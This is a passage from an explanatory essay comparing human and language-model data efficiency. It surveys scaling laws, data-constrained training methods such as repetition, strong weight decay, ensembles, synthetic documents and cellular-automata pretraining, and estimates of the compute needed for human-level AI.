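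Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B, for example, on about 220 times the compute-optimal amount of text for its size, and the corrected law gives a k of 7.6. With unlimited parameters, a model could match it using roughly 100 billion tokens instead of 36 trillion, a reduction by a factor of about 350. Qwen3-8B was trained on 270,000 times as much language as a 12-year-old has heard, so size could account for a factor of 350 and would leave a factor of about 770 unexplained. For small models trained on a lot of text, size could therefore explain far more of the gap than Patel's factor of ten suggests. But Videau and colleagues found that the law is less accurate for such models.

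Patel also says that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. This is true for constants close to the fitted ones, but the saving is very sensitive to β. If α and β are equal, the saving for a compute-optimal model is a factor of 2^(1/β).

| Value of α and β | Saving from unlimited parameters |
|---|---|
| 0.37 | 6.5-fold |
| 0.20 | 32-fold |
| 0.10 | 1,000-fold |
| 0.075 | 10,000-fold |

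A 10,000-fold saving would require β to be about a fifth of its corrected value. Doubling the data would then shrink the data term by only 5%, instead of the 22% that the corrected fit implies. An error that large seems unlikely within the range where researchers have measured the curve.

### Does the formula apply to a huge model with very little data?

A brain-sized model trained on as much language as a child encounters would be far outside that range. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to models with at most 16 billion parameters. Even GPT-3 was trained on almost two tokens per parameter, whereas a network with 100 trillion parameters trained on 133 million tokens would have about 750,000 parameters per token.

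The models behind the law were also trained on each passage only once, so those with less text had fewer updates to their parameters. The data term combines the effects of less text and fewer updates. A very large network trained repeatedly on a small collection might learn more from it than the formula predicts, and people do something similar when they replay memories. Or the network might memorise the text and get worse at predicting anything new. Patel's derivation can't show which would happen, because it assumes that training works as it did in the original experiments.

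The calculation is therefore good evidence that adding parameters without changing current training methods won't make models learn as efficiently as people. It is much weaker evidence about what a brain-sized network could do with a different training method.

### Branwen's proposal for a brain-sized network

Branwen suggests such a method, based on an effect called grokking. Researchers at OpenAI trained small networks on simple arithmetic. The networks soon memorised all the training examples but got nearly every new problem wrong. When the researchers kept training them for much longer, some networks began to solve new problems too.

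The usual explanation involves weight decay, a common training technique that keeps pushing parameters towards zero. Memorising answers takes many large, precise parameters, so over a long enough run weight decay can favour a general rule instead.

Branwen thinks today's language models settle too early on a nearby solution that lowers the loss through memorised facts and statistical shortcuts. An enormous supply of new text then lets them keep improving without finding deeper rules. Branwen would instead train a network of more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million words. The text would be as varied as possible, with repetition and trivia removed, and the network could go through it several times.

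During training, the learning rate would repeatedly rise and fall. A high rate would throw the network out of its current solution, which Branwen calls catapulting, and a low rate would let it settle into a better one. Size matters because a network with far more parameters than it needs should have many smooth paths between solutions. Branwen therefore thinks a mixture-of-experts design would be risky, since it leaves fewer connections between the network's parts.

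The 100 trillion figure is a rough guess. Networks in grokking experiments are usually several orders of magnitude larger than their tasks seem to require, and Branwen assumes GPT-4 had about a trillion parameters.

Branwen's account would explain some odd differences between people and language models. A model can memorise a page after reading it once and stores more facts than any person, but it sometimes makes mistakes that a person with the same knowledge would not. People forget most of what they read and nearly all of their early childhood, yet they apply what they have learned more reliably. On this account, people's poor memory is a side effect of a training process that keeps disrupting memorised details.

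The proposal has very little direct evidence, and Branwen rates it "unlikely". Almost nobody has studied language models with more than 10 trillion parameters, or tried rising and falling learning rates on large models. Goedecke thinks the idea is worth testing but mentions two results that count against it. Years of BabyLM contests haven't produced a sudden leap in ability from a small dataset, and neither has an experiment that trained a 9-billion-parameter model on limited data.

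Goedecke expects Branwen to reply that those models were far too small and perhaps not trained long enough. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the proposal hard to disprove. A full-scale run would look like a failure for weeks or months before it succeeded, if it ever did, and a supporter could always ask for a larger network or more time. It is also unclear whether language contains rules as simple as those in the arithmetic experiments. No rule would let a model work out the capital of a country it had never read about, although people can't do that either.

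Branwen describes a cheaper test using arithmetic. Researchers would select the hardest 0.1% of problems and train small models of several sizes, some in the usual way and some by catapulting. The catapulted models could be worse on average and still support the idea if their errors on the hardest problems fell faster as the models grew. If they didn't, there would be much less reason to spend billions of dollars on the full version.

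### A different scaling law or a different algorithm?

Millidge considered two explanations for human data efficiency. The brain might follow much the same scaling law as artificial networks and compensate for its lack of data with a huge number of parameters, or it might follow a better law, under which data matters less. Millidge thought the second was more likely, perhaps combined with some extra size.

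One of Millidge's reasons is that animals have only a lifetime's data to learn from, so evolution would have strongly favoured brains that learn quickly. Another is that large and small mammals probably receive similar amounts of sight and sound, yet some have evolved much larger visual and auditory areas. If a lack of data were limiting the performance of those areas, enlarging them would have been a poor use of energy. Millidge didn't regard either argument as conclusive, and the comparison between species depends on a guess about how much useful information each animal receives.

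A learner could need far less data than a language model even with the same scaling exponents. In the Chinchilla formula, a learner with the same β but a value of B that is 29 times smaller could reach the same data term with 10,000 times less data. Its curve would have the same shape as a language model's but would start much lower. Useful structure present from birth could make B smaller, and so could better choices about what to learn from.

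Byrnes goes further and argues that the brain uses a different kind of algorithm. People keep learning throughout life. They also build a model of the world and use it to plan, which researchers call model-based reinforcement learning. Pretraining adjusts a language model directly towards the next word in the text, but a child who wants to repeat a word has to discover which mouth movements produce it. Byrnes adds that the small circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

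None of these differences by itself shows why people need less data. Branwen doubts that the brain has a much better learning rule, because the biologically realistic rules researchers have proposed perform no better than the standard way of training networks, and often perform worse. Human brains also look much like scaled-up versions of other primates' brains, which suggests that size made more difference to human intelligence than any new design. But this is only evidence about how people differ from other primates, and all primates could share a learning method that is better than the one developers use.

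### What happens when vision models get a child's experience?

Experiments on vision test the argument from size more directly, because researchers can train models on video from cameras worn on people's heads. In *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, Orhan (2021) estimated that a model of fixed size would need between a million and a billion years of this video to recognise objects as well as a person does.

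Two years later, *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (Orhan, 2023) reached a very different conclusion by scaling up model size and image resolution along with the data. Orhan trained 78 models with between 22 million and 633 million parameters. The smallest datasets contained half an hour of video and the largest about 5,000 hours, most of it from head cameras. The models learned by filling in images that were 80% hidden, so the videos needed no labels.

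Orhan then fine-tuned the models on a small number of labelled photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories of object. A model's answer counted as correct if the right category was among its top five guesses. Orhan took 90% as the lower limit of human performance and fitted this formula to the results:

accuracy = (a₁ + b₁ log hours) × (a₂ + b₂ log parameters) × (a₃ + b₃ log pixels)

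The table shows the accuracy of the largest model Orhan trained and the predicted accuracy of two larger ones. The last two columns give accuracy after fine-tuning on about 1% or on 2% of ImageNet's labelled photographs.

| | Hours of video | Parameters | Image width in pixels | Accuracy with 1% | Accuracy with 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 5,000 | 0.6 billion | 476 | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Predicted | 10,000 | 1.3 billion | 672 | 71.8% | 83.1% |
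| Predicted | 20,000 | 2.5 billion | 952 | 83.5% | 93.6% |

The largest case would need 2.3 years of continuous video, or about twice that many years of waking life. If the prediction is right, a model could match people on this test with a human amount of visual experience and no special design. Its size would matter greatly, but it would have 40,000 times fewer parameters than the 100 trillion synapses that Orhan estimates the brain uses for vision.

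The prediction passes 90% only with the larger set of labelled photographs. The smaller set matches what participants saw in the human experiment, but Orhan allows the extra labels because the participants already knew the names of many objects. Unusual pictures, such as sketches and distorted photographs, are harder, and people get 72.3% of them right. Even with 25 times as much of everything, including 14 years of video, Orhan predicts 70.6% with the extra labels and 45.0% without them.

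Much of the contrast with Patel's result comes from the form of the equations. The Chinchilla law adds the effects of parameters and data, which limits how far one can replace the other. Orhan's formula multiplies them, so each increase in data helps a larger model more, and there is no such limit. Neither formula can be right at the extremes. Orhan's, for example, would eventually predict an accuracy above 100%. Orhan got broadly similar predictions from two alternative formulas for moderate increases in scale, but the central prediction still depends on extrapolating to a model that Orhan hadn't trained.

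In *HVM-1* (Orhan, 2024), models trained on short video clips recognised objects better than same-sized models trained on separate images from the same videos. The human-level target may therefore be easier to reach than the 2023 study suggested, although small differences in the training settings make the comparison uncertain. The models had 633 million parameters, so they didn't test the prediction about larger ones. The videos also came from hundreds of people, which gave the models more variety than one child sees.

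A later experiment got much more from less video by changing the training task. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) used 868 hours of recordings from cameras worn by young children. They trained a network to fill in a video frame, given a tenth of it and a complete frame from a fraction of a second earlier. The earlier frame shows what the objects look like, so the network can use the few visible patches of the later one to work out how they moved.

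Once the model was trained, the researchers could get answers from it by altering the input and watching how the prediction changed. To find the edges of a cup, for example, they moved one small patch of it and checked which other parts of the picture moved too. The model judged which of two points was farther away with more than 90% accuracy, and on several other tasks it came close to specialised systems trained on human labels. It did almost as well when trained on only 132 hours from a single child.

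Size doesn't explain that result, since the networks had 170 million and 1 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. When the researchers hid equal parts of both frames, so that the network no longer had to separate appearance from movement, performance fell sharply. Aw and colleagues conclude that scale is enough when data is plentiful, but built-in structure is better when data is limited. Their model doesn't learn the names of things, though, and its predictions are blurry when several outcomes are possible.

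Learning names from a child's experience is much harder for current methods. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two common types of model on 863 hours of infants' video and the speech recorded with it. Both types scored close to chance at matching words and simple sentences to pictures. The same designs did far better after training on a similar amount of carefully captioned images, and came close to a standard model trained on images from across the web.

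The researchers measured how closely the words matched what was in view, on a scale where 0 means no better than random pairing. The captioned images scored 0.92 and the infants' video 0.01. Parents often talk about things their child isn't looking at, yet children still learn to speak. Lin and colleagues didn't test very large models, so a brain-sized one might still succeed where theirs failed. They set up a public contest in which entrants may train only on those 863 hours, so any improvement must come from the model or the way it learns.

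## Can extra compute stand in for missing data?

Extra compute can replace some missing data, but not nearly enough to match how efficiently people learn. In small experiments, researchers have trained models with about a quarter of the text that ordinary training with repetition needs, but this took thousands of times the compute of a single efficient pass through the same text.

The LessWrong post that tries to explain away the gap between people and models makes the broader claim that most known ways to learn from less data use more compute per example. A model can train on the same example repeatedly, generate new examples from it, or predict what would have followed a different action. Developers had little reason to use these methods while new text was easy to get. But *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at 3% a year, while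 the compute developers use for pretraining grows fourfold each year.

### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure the value of repeated text. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters for four passes over 44 billion tokens, and another of the same size for one pass over 178 billion tokens. The first model's loss was only 0.5% higher, with a quarter of the data. It took no extra compute, because both models processed the same number of tokens.

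Later passes are worth less. The researchers fitted this formula, where U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of passes after the first:

effective data = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)))

| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text | Average value of each token read |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 times the original | 93% |
| 16 | 10.5 times | 66% |
| 40 | 14.9 times | 37% |
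| Unlimited | 16 times | Close to zero |

Beyond a few passes, then, saving data requires extra compute. With 100 million tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got the lowest loss by using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes as the most efficient single-pass run, which took about 7,000 times the compute. The total was still only about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's, so even very inefficient training is practical when the dataset is this small.

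Too many passes over the same text cause overfitting, but the formula implies that extra passes never do harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore added a penalty to the Chinchilla law. In its simplest version, the penalty is proportional to R × N/U, where N is the number of parameters, so it is largest for large models trained on little text. A fuller version, in which each further pass does more damage than the one before, fits better.

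They tested the law by training the model it predicted would be best. For 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, each law predicts a different best model.

| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, treating repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

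In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and found that repeated text becomes less useful as models and datasets grow. They estimate that the popular advice to train for four passes over the data suits only models of about 3 billion parameters with a compute-optimal amount of text, and that larger models should be trained for fewer passes.

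Their fitted exponents imply that the maximum gain from rereading depends almost entirely on the amount of distinct text. Unlimited passes would make 100 million tokens as useful as about 31 times as much fresh text, 10 billion tokens about 5 times and 10 trillion tokens only 1.25 times. The last figure extrapolates to hundreds of times more text than the researchers used. If the trend holds, rereading helps a great deal when the dataset is about as large as the language a child hears, but hardly at all with the datasets used to train leading models.

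### Unlimited compute on a fixed dataset

Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could do with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. Adding parameters and passes over the data in the ordinary way soon led to overfitting, and the best loss they could reach by doing so was 3.75.

They then strengthened weight decay, which discourages memorising. The largest models worked best with about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, the loss kept falling as models grew, up to the largest they tried, which had 1.4 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the results levels off at a loss of 3.43.

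Ensembles, which combine the predictions of separately trained models, did better still. Each model starts from different random parameters and trains on the text in a different order, so each probably learns somewhat different patterns. An ensemble of three models, each with 300 million parameters, beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

| Method | Estimated lowest loss | Saving in data |
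|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with repetition | 3.75 | – |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited parameters | 3.43 | 2.3-fold |
| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited models | 3.17 | 5.2-fold |

The last two rows are extrapolations. Among the models Kim and colleagues trained, the best single model cut the data needed by a factor of 2.1, and an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters cut it by a factor of 3.75.

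These results also bear on whether a brain-sized model would need much less data. The fitted curve puts the single model with 1.4 billion parameters within 0.04 of its limit, so making it 100,000 times larger would barely help. The curve is fitted to only four model sizes, but it covers large models trained repeatedly on a small text, a case the Chinchilla experiments did not test.

The ensemble would use about 11,000 times as much compute as a compute-optimal model making a single pass through 200 million tokens. Under the researchers' rule for ensembles, each of the five models would make about 16 passes through the text, for a total of 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The compute-optimal model would have about 10 million parameters and need 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

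An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to run, but a single small model can be trained to keep most of the benefit. Kim and colleagues had eight models with 300 million parameters generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. This is a form of distillation, which trains one model on another's output. A single model had a loss of 3.57, the ensemble 3.32 and the distilled model 3.36, so the distilled model kept 83% of the ensemble's gain. Distilling just one model into a new model of the same design also lowered the loss, to about 3.43.

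The most striking data saving came from teaching mathematics to an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B. It had already been trained on trillions of tokens, so this was closer to an adult taking a course than to a child learning to speak. After training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, an ensemble of eight models averaged 40.6% across three tests, while one model trained with the original settings on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Kim and colleagues put the saving at 17.5-fold, but part of it came from better settings that the 73-billion-token run didn't use. Smaller training batches and repeated passes over the data raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 35.8% on the same 4 billion tokens.

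#### Results from 2026

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, combined strong weight decay with another way to limit memorisation. The model processes each passage twice, once as written and once with random tokens hidden, and predicts the next token both times. Hiding tokens makes it harder for the model to recognise a passage by an accidental detail, such as a rare name. They estimate that the method helps as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. Processing each passage twice roughly doubles the compute per training step.

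Xu and colleagues also show how comparing a method with a poorly tuned model can exaggerate a saving. Earlier studies had found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens, coped with repeated text much better than ordinary ones. Xu and colleagues reproduced that result with the usual weight decay, getting losses of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, which suggests that most of the apparent advantage had come from poor settings for the ordinary model.

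The same caution applies to the 5.2-fold saving, since Kim and colleagues measured it against training with standard weight decay. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay alone cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%. Once developers routinely use strong weight decay, the remaining methods add less.

### Making new text from old

A model can also write its own training data. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, the method has three steps:

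1. A program searches the training collection for pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and the code that implements it.
2. A model pretrained on the collection learns to write one document of each pair when given the other.
3. That model writes new documents based on texts from the whole collection, and a fresh model trains on the real and synthetic documents together.

Ordinary pretraining treats documents separately, so a model can miss connections between them. To generate a new document related to an existing one, a model has to infer what the two have in common. For example, given a review of coffee shops in San Diego, one model generated an essay about espresso machines.

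Yang and colleagues tested the method on models with 3 billion parameters. In each experiment, all the models processed the same number of tokens, but the amount of distinct real text varied.

| | Smaller experiment | Larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 200 billion | 1 trillion |
| Distinct real text available | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| Synthetic text added | 75 billion | 125 billion |
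| Accuracy on questions, with repetition only | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Gain from synthetic text | 2.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Gain from much more real text instead | 5.5 points | 1.7 points |

Synthetic text therefore delivered 42% of the benefit of more real text in the smaller experiment and 48% in the larger one. The LessWrong post reports up to about 60% for results that include a 6-billion-parameter model. The extra real text was 20 times the original amount in the smaller experiment, but only about 10 times in the larger one because the researchers ran out of distinct documents.

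If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of text, getting 42% of the benefit of 20 times more data is equivalent to having about 3.5 times as much data, not eight times as much. The true figure is probably lower, because a few passes through 50 billion tokens would have been nearly as good as 200 billion new ones.

Matching the number of training tokens also leaves out the compute needed to produce the synthetic documents. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, generating 75 billion tokens adds about an eighth to the compute of the final training run. The model that generates them must also be pretrained, which could nearly double the total. Yang and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the same repeated text gained 2.7 points, slightly more than the gain from synthetic documents. Doubling the model's size also doubles the compute,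 so the larger model and the synthetic documents gave similar gains for similar compute.

An automated check found factual errors in 15% of the synthetic documents in the smaller experiment and 9% in the larger one, compared with 2% of real documents.

Simple paraphrasing is less promising at large scale. Qin and colleagues had a small language model rewrite documents as questions, tables and other formats. Training on these rewrites worked better than repeating the original documents for models with fewer than about 50 million parameters, but repetition worked better above about 190 million when the amount of text was compute-optimal. The rewriting model had also learned from far more text than the models it was helping, so the paraphrases may have included some of its extra knowledge.

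### Practising in an imagined world

A program that takes actions can learn from less real experience if it learns to predict what its actions will do and then practises on those predictions. This is called model-based reinforcement learning, and Steven Byrnes thinks the brain uses it.

EfficientZero V2, a system from 2024, uses much more computation for each moment of Atari play so that it can learn more from it. Before each move, it samples several possible actions and predicts what would follow with its learned model, using most of the computation on the promising actions. It also goes back over old moves with its latest model to work out what it should have done.

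The standard test allows 100,000 moves, or about two hours of play per game. On a scale where the human score is 1, EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43, with a median of 1.29. But it beat the human score on only 15 of the 26 games, and some of its failures were large. It scored 62,000 in Asterix, where the human score was 8,500, but only 100 in the detective game Private Eye, where the human score was about 70,000.

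It tends to do worst at games with rare rewards, long chains of actions or large mazes, where people's prior knowledge probably helps most.

Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, which takes thousands of actions in the right order. Its developers first trained a video model on 2,500 hours of recorded play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 then practised inside that model without playing the real game. It was the first program to obtain diamonds from recordings alone, and it did much better than earlier imitation methods that used 100 times as much data.

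It also learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the mouse and keyboard record. Even so, a person playing eight hours a day would take ten months to play all 2,500 hours.

Nobody has built a world model broad enough to cover the range of tasks that language models do. Developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where running the code or checking the answer takes less compute than predicting the result.

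### Should imagined experience count as data?

Byrnes accepts that these methods are useful when compute is plentiful and data is scarce, but objects to using them in comparisons with people. Someone replaying a chess game in their head isn't paying attention to much else, so mental practice takes the place of new experience. A machine can add millions of imagined games to its real ones. Byrnes's example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, which played 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had imagined the rest, Byrnes would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how it learns.

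The same objection applies to rereading. Counted this way, Kim and colleagues' ensemble of five models read about 16 billion tokens, not 200 million.

A rough calculation supports Byrnes. BabyLM allows ten passes over the data. Hearing 100 million words ten times at 150 words a minute would take 111,000 hours, more than the 105,000 hours in the first 12 years of life, including sleep. A child could replay that much language by age 12 only at faster than speaking speed. A commenter suggested that people might run fast, unconscious simulations, but Byrnes didn't find that plausible.

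Whether to count repeated text depends on the purpose. A developer who has run out of text needs to know how much distinct text a model requires. But if a model matches a child only after training on the same text a hundred times, it probably isn't learning the way the child does, and the child's efficiency still needs explaining.

### A method that saves both data and compute

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) found an exception to the rule that using less data requires more compute. Before ordinary pretraining, they briefly trained language models on moving patterns that contain no language.

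Each pattern starts as a 12 × 12 grid of cells, each in one of ten states. A small network with random parameters sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours, and repeating this step produces a series of grids. Every series uses a different network, so the language model can't memorise one rule and has to work out each new rule from the grids it has already seen. The researchers discarded patterns that were too simple, judging simplicity by how much an ordinary file-compression program could shrink them.

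A model with 3 billion parameters was trained first on 164 million tokens of these patterns, then on up to 98 billion tokens of educational web text. Its final perplexity was 6% lower than that of a model trained only on the text. It matched the other model's final result with 1.6 times fewer tokens, even counting the patterns, which saved more than a third of both the text and the compute.

Real text worked less well for the first stage. In a test with a different collection of web pages, models that started with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text had about 5% higher perplexity than models that started with a tenth as many tokens of patterns. Most of the benefit of the patterns was in the attention layers, which suggests that the patterns taught the model a general ability to find rules in the preceding text.

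The effect on practical tasks was smaller. When 1.6-billion-parameter models had 32 attempts at each school mathematics problem, the share they solved rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

The LessWrong post predicts that gains like this will run out, after which further savings will require more compute, but this is a guess about future research. The program that generates the patterns is very short, so a genome might hold a similar one.

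### How far the savings go

| Method | Data saved | Compute | Most distinct text tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes | Nearly 4-fold | The same as for fresh text | 44 billion tokens |
| Strong weight decay and five models | 3.75-fold, beyond repetition | About 11,000 times one efficient pass | 200 million tokens |
| Hiding random tokens | 1.3-fold | About double | 400 million tokens |
| Synthetic documents | 3.5-fold at most | Up to about double | 50 billion tokens |
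| Cellular automata | 1.6-fold | Over a third less | 98 billion tokens |

If all of these savings were independent, which is an optimistic assumption, the last four rows would multiply to about 27. Unlimited rereading could add another factor of 16 for a small dataset, for a total of about 440. That would cut GPT-3's gap with a 12-year-old from 2,300-fold to about 5-fold, and Qwen3-8B's from 270,000-fold to about 600-fold.

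The real total would be smaller because several of the methods work by preventing memorisation, so their benefits overlap. Nobody has combined them all. Yang and colleagues warn that a model trained on too little text may not write coherent documents, which could rule out their method for a dataset the size of a child's experience. Without their method, the product falls to about 125. With trillions of tokens, synthetic documents become practical, but rereading loses most of its value.

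Kim and colleagues expect their data saving to stay about the same as datasets grow, because their curves for ordinary and improved training fall at similar rates. They fitted those curves to results from four dataset sizes, the largest being 1.6 billion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on more than 20,000 times as many tokens.

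## How much more compute would human-level intelligence take?

Estimates of the compute needed to train a human-level AI system range from a fifth of GPT-3's training compute to 10⁴¹ FLOP, or 10¹⁵ times the roughly 10²⁶ FLOP used to train a leading model in 2026. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about how much experience the system would need to learn from. Training a brain-sized network on as much language as one person encounters would take less compute than GPT-3 did, but training it the way developers now train language models would take about 10,000 times as much as a leading 2026 model. High ability doesn't always require human learning efficiency or that much compute, though. In November 2026, AI systems that learn far less efficiently than people proved two famous mathematical conjectures.

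### A brain's computation, multiplied by a lifetime

The simplest estimate multiplies the brain's computing speed by the time a person takes to grow up. The speed estimate comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that drew on consultations with more than 30 experts.

Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's compute relies most on counting the signals that cross synapses. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to do everything a brain does, given the right software, and puts the chance that it takes more than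 10²¹ at under 10%.

Researchers can check estimates of the brain's compute against the retina, whose function they understand fairly well, but the check is imprecise. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion, as the retina does, takes 10⁹ calculations a second. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed. Neural networks that predict its output in detail use roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ for the whole brain.

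A person reaches the age of 32 after about 10⁹ seconds, so the central estimate is

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is three times GPT-3's training compute, and less than Alibaba used to train Qwen3-8B. Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain's speed gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, and even the top of that range is about as much compute as training a leading model took in 2026.

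Carlsmith estimated the compute needed to run a system as capable as the brain, and warned that creating or training one is a substantial further challenge. Multiplying this figure to get the compute needed for training is the weak step, because it assumes a learning method as efficient as the brain's. By this estimate, Qwen3-8B received more computation in training than a brain performs in 32 years, and it's nowhere near human level.

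### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra tried to allow for less efficient learning. She estimated how much compute it would take, using 2020 methods, to train transformative AI, meaning a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She made six estimates, which she called biological anchors, and weighted them by how plausible she found them. The figures below come from Epoch AI's summary of the report, *Grokking bioanchors*.

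| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much compute as a brain performs by age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | A model with the brain's speed learns from examples lasting up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | Examples last up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long tasks | Examples last up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
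| Genome | The model has the brain's speed but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much compute as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. Cotra's lifetime figure is 10,000 times what you get by multiplying Carlsmith's speed by 32 years, partly because human-made things are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

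Cotra considered the effective horizon length the largest source of uncertainty. This is how much experience each example must contain to show whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A language model gets feedback after every token, while the head of a company may wait a year to find out whether a plan worked. A model that had to learn from millions of such plans would need millions of simulated years. The plausible values span a factor of a billion, and nobody could measure the right one.

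The anchors, combined with forecasts of cheaper chips, better algorithms and higher spending, gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2052. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), Cotra moved her own median to 2040. She had come to think that a model could be transformative just by automating AI research. Programming and machine learning offer plenty of short tasks with quick feedback, so such a model might not need to learn new skills efficiently. It could then help develop systems that do.

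The Chinchilla law, by contrast, implied a higher estimate. Cotra had assumed that the data a model needs grows as its parameter count to the power 0.8. If data should instead grow in direct proportion to parameters, as the Chinchilla law implies, a model of fixed, brain-like size takes more compute to train. Commenters replied that this was a reason not to fix the size. They argued that if evolution enlarged the brain to make up for scarce data, a smaller model trained on more data might do as well.

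### Working backwards from the loss

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, avoided the comparison with brains. Their "direct approach" uses a scaling law to estimate when a model's writing would become indistinguishable from an expert's. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The gap between a model's loss and the floor, E, measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge about whether a person or the model wrote the text.
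2. To be 90% sure, the judge needs evidence of ln 9, or about 2.2, and therefore has to read 2.2/(loss − E) tokens.
3. Human judges use evidence less well, so the number is multiplied by a "slowdown factor".
4. If a human judge could read an entire scientific paper without being able to tell, the model counts as able to do the work of a scientist.
5. The scaling law converts the required loss into training compute.

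According to Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an average paper is about 5,600 tokens long and the default slowdown factor is 53. The loss must therefore come within 2.2 × 53/5,600, or 0.021, of the floor. Chinchilla's loss was about 0.16 above the floor. Epoch AI also allows for much longer texts, with a midpoint of about 21,000 tokens. The table shows what the Chinchilla law then implies for a compute-optimal model.

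| Text the judge reads | FLOP, with the published constants | FLOP, with the corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 5,600 tokens | 5 × 10³⁰ | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| 21,000 tokens | 3 × 10³⁴ | 8 × 10³¹ |

*A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* puts the central estimate at 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, in line with the published constants. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that Epoch AI relied on those constants before correcting them. The correction alone cuts the estimate by a factor of 100 or more, so the forecast dates become earlier, as Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reports.

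The slowdown factor matters even more, and it comes from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. Their answers put it between about 10 and 290, with a 15% chance that it is lower and a 15% chance that it is higher. Under the corrected law, going from 10 to 290 changes the compute required by a factor of more than 100 million. The result also depends heavily on the exact value of the floor, because the method extrapolates to models whose loss is almost at the floor.

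Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper limit because an AI model could do useful science before it could pass as a scientist, just as a chess program can beat every human without playing like one. The forecasting model therefore shifts the estimates downwards before comparing them with projected compute. Its latest version gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030. The estimates could also be too low, since an AI model might write a convincing paper about an experiment that wouldn't work.

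### Could one gaming computer be enough?

Steven Byrnes thinks the example of the brain suggests that human-level intelligence would take very little compute. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), he gives a 75% chance that a single gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AI system as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. His estimate assumes that researchers already know how to build such a system and have had a few years to make it efficient.

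Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of signals but argues for the low end of each range, arriving at a conservative upper limit of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The card can do about 8 × 10¹³. Byrnes argues partly that imitating the brain's hardware takes more compute than is needed to get the same results. For example, the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. Copying it faithfully in software took a 3-gigahertz computer, a thousand times faster, but looser imitations ran the same games well enough on 25-megahertz machines.

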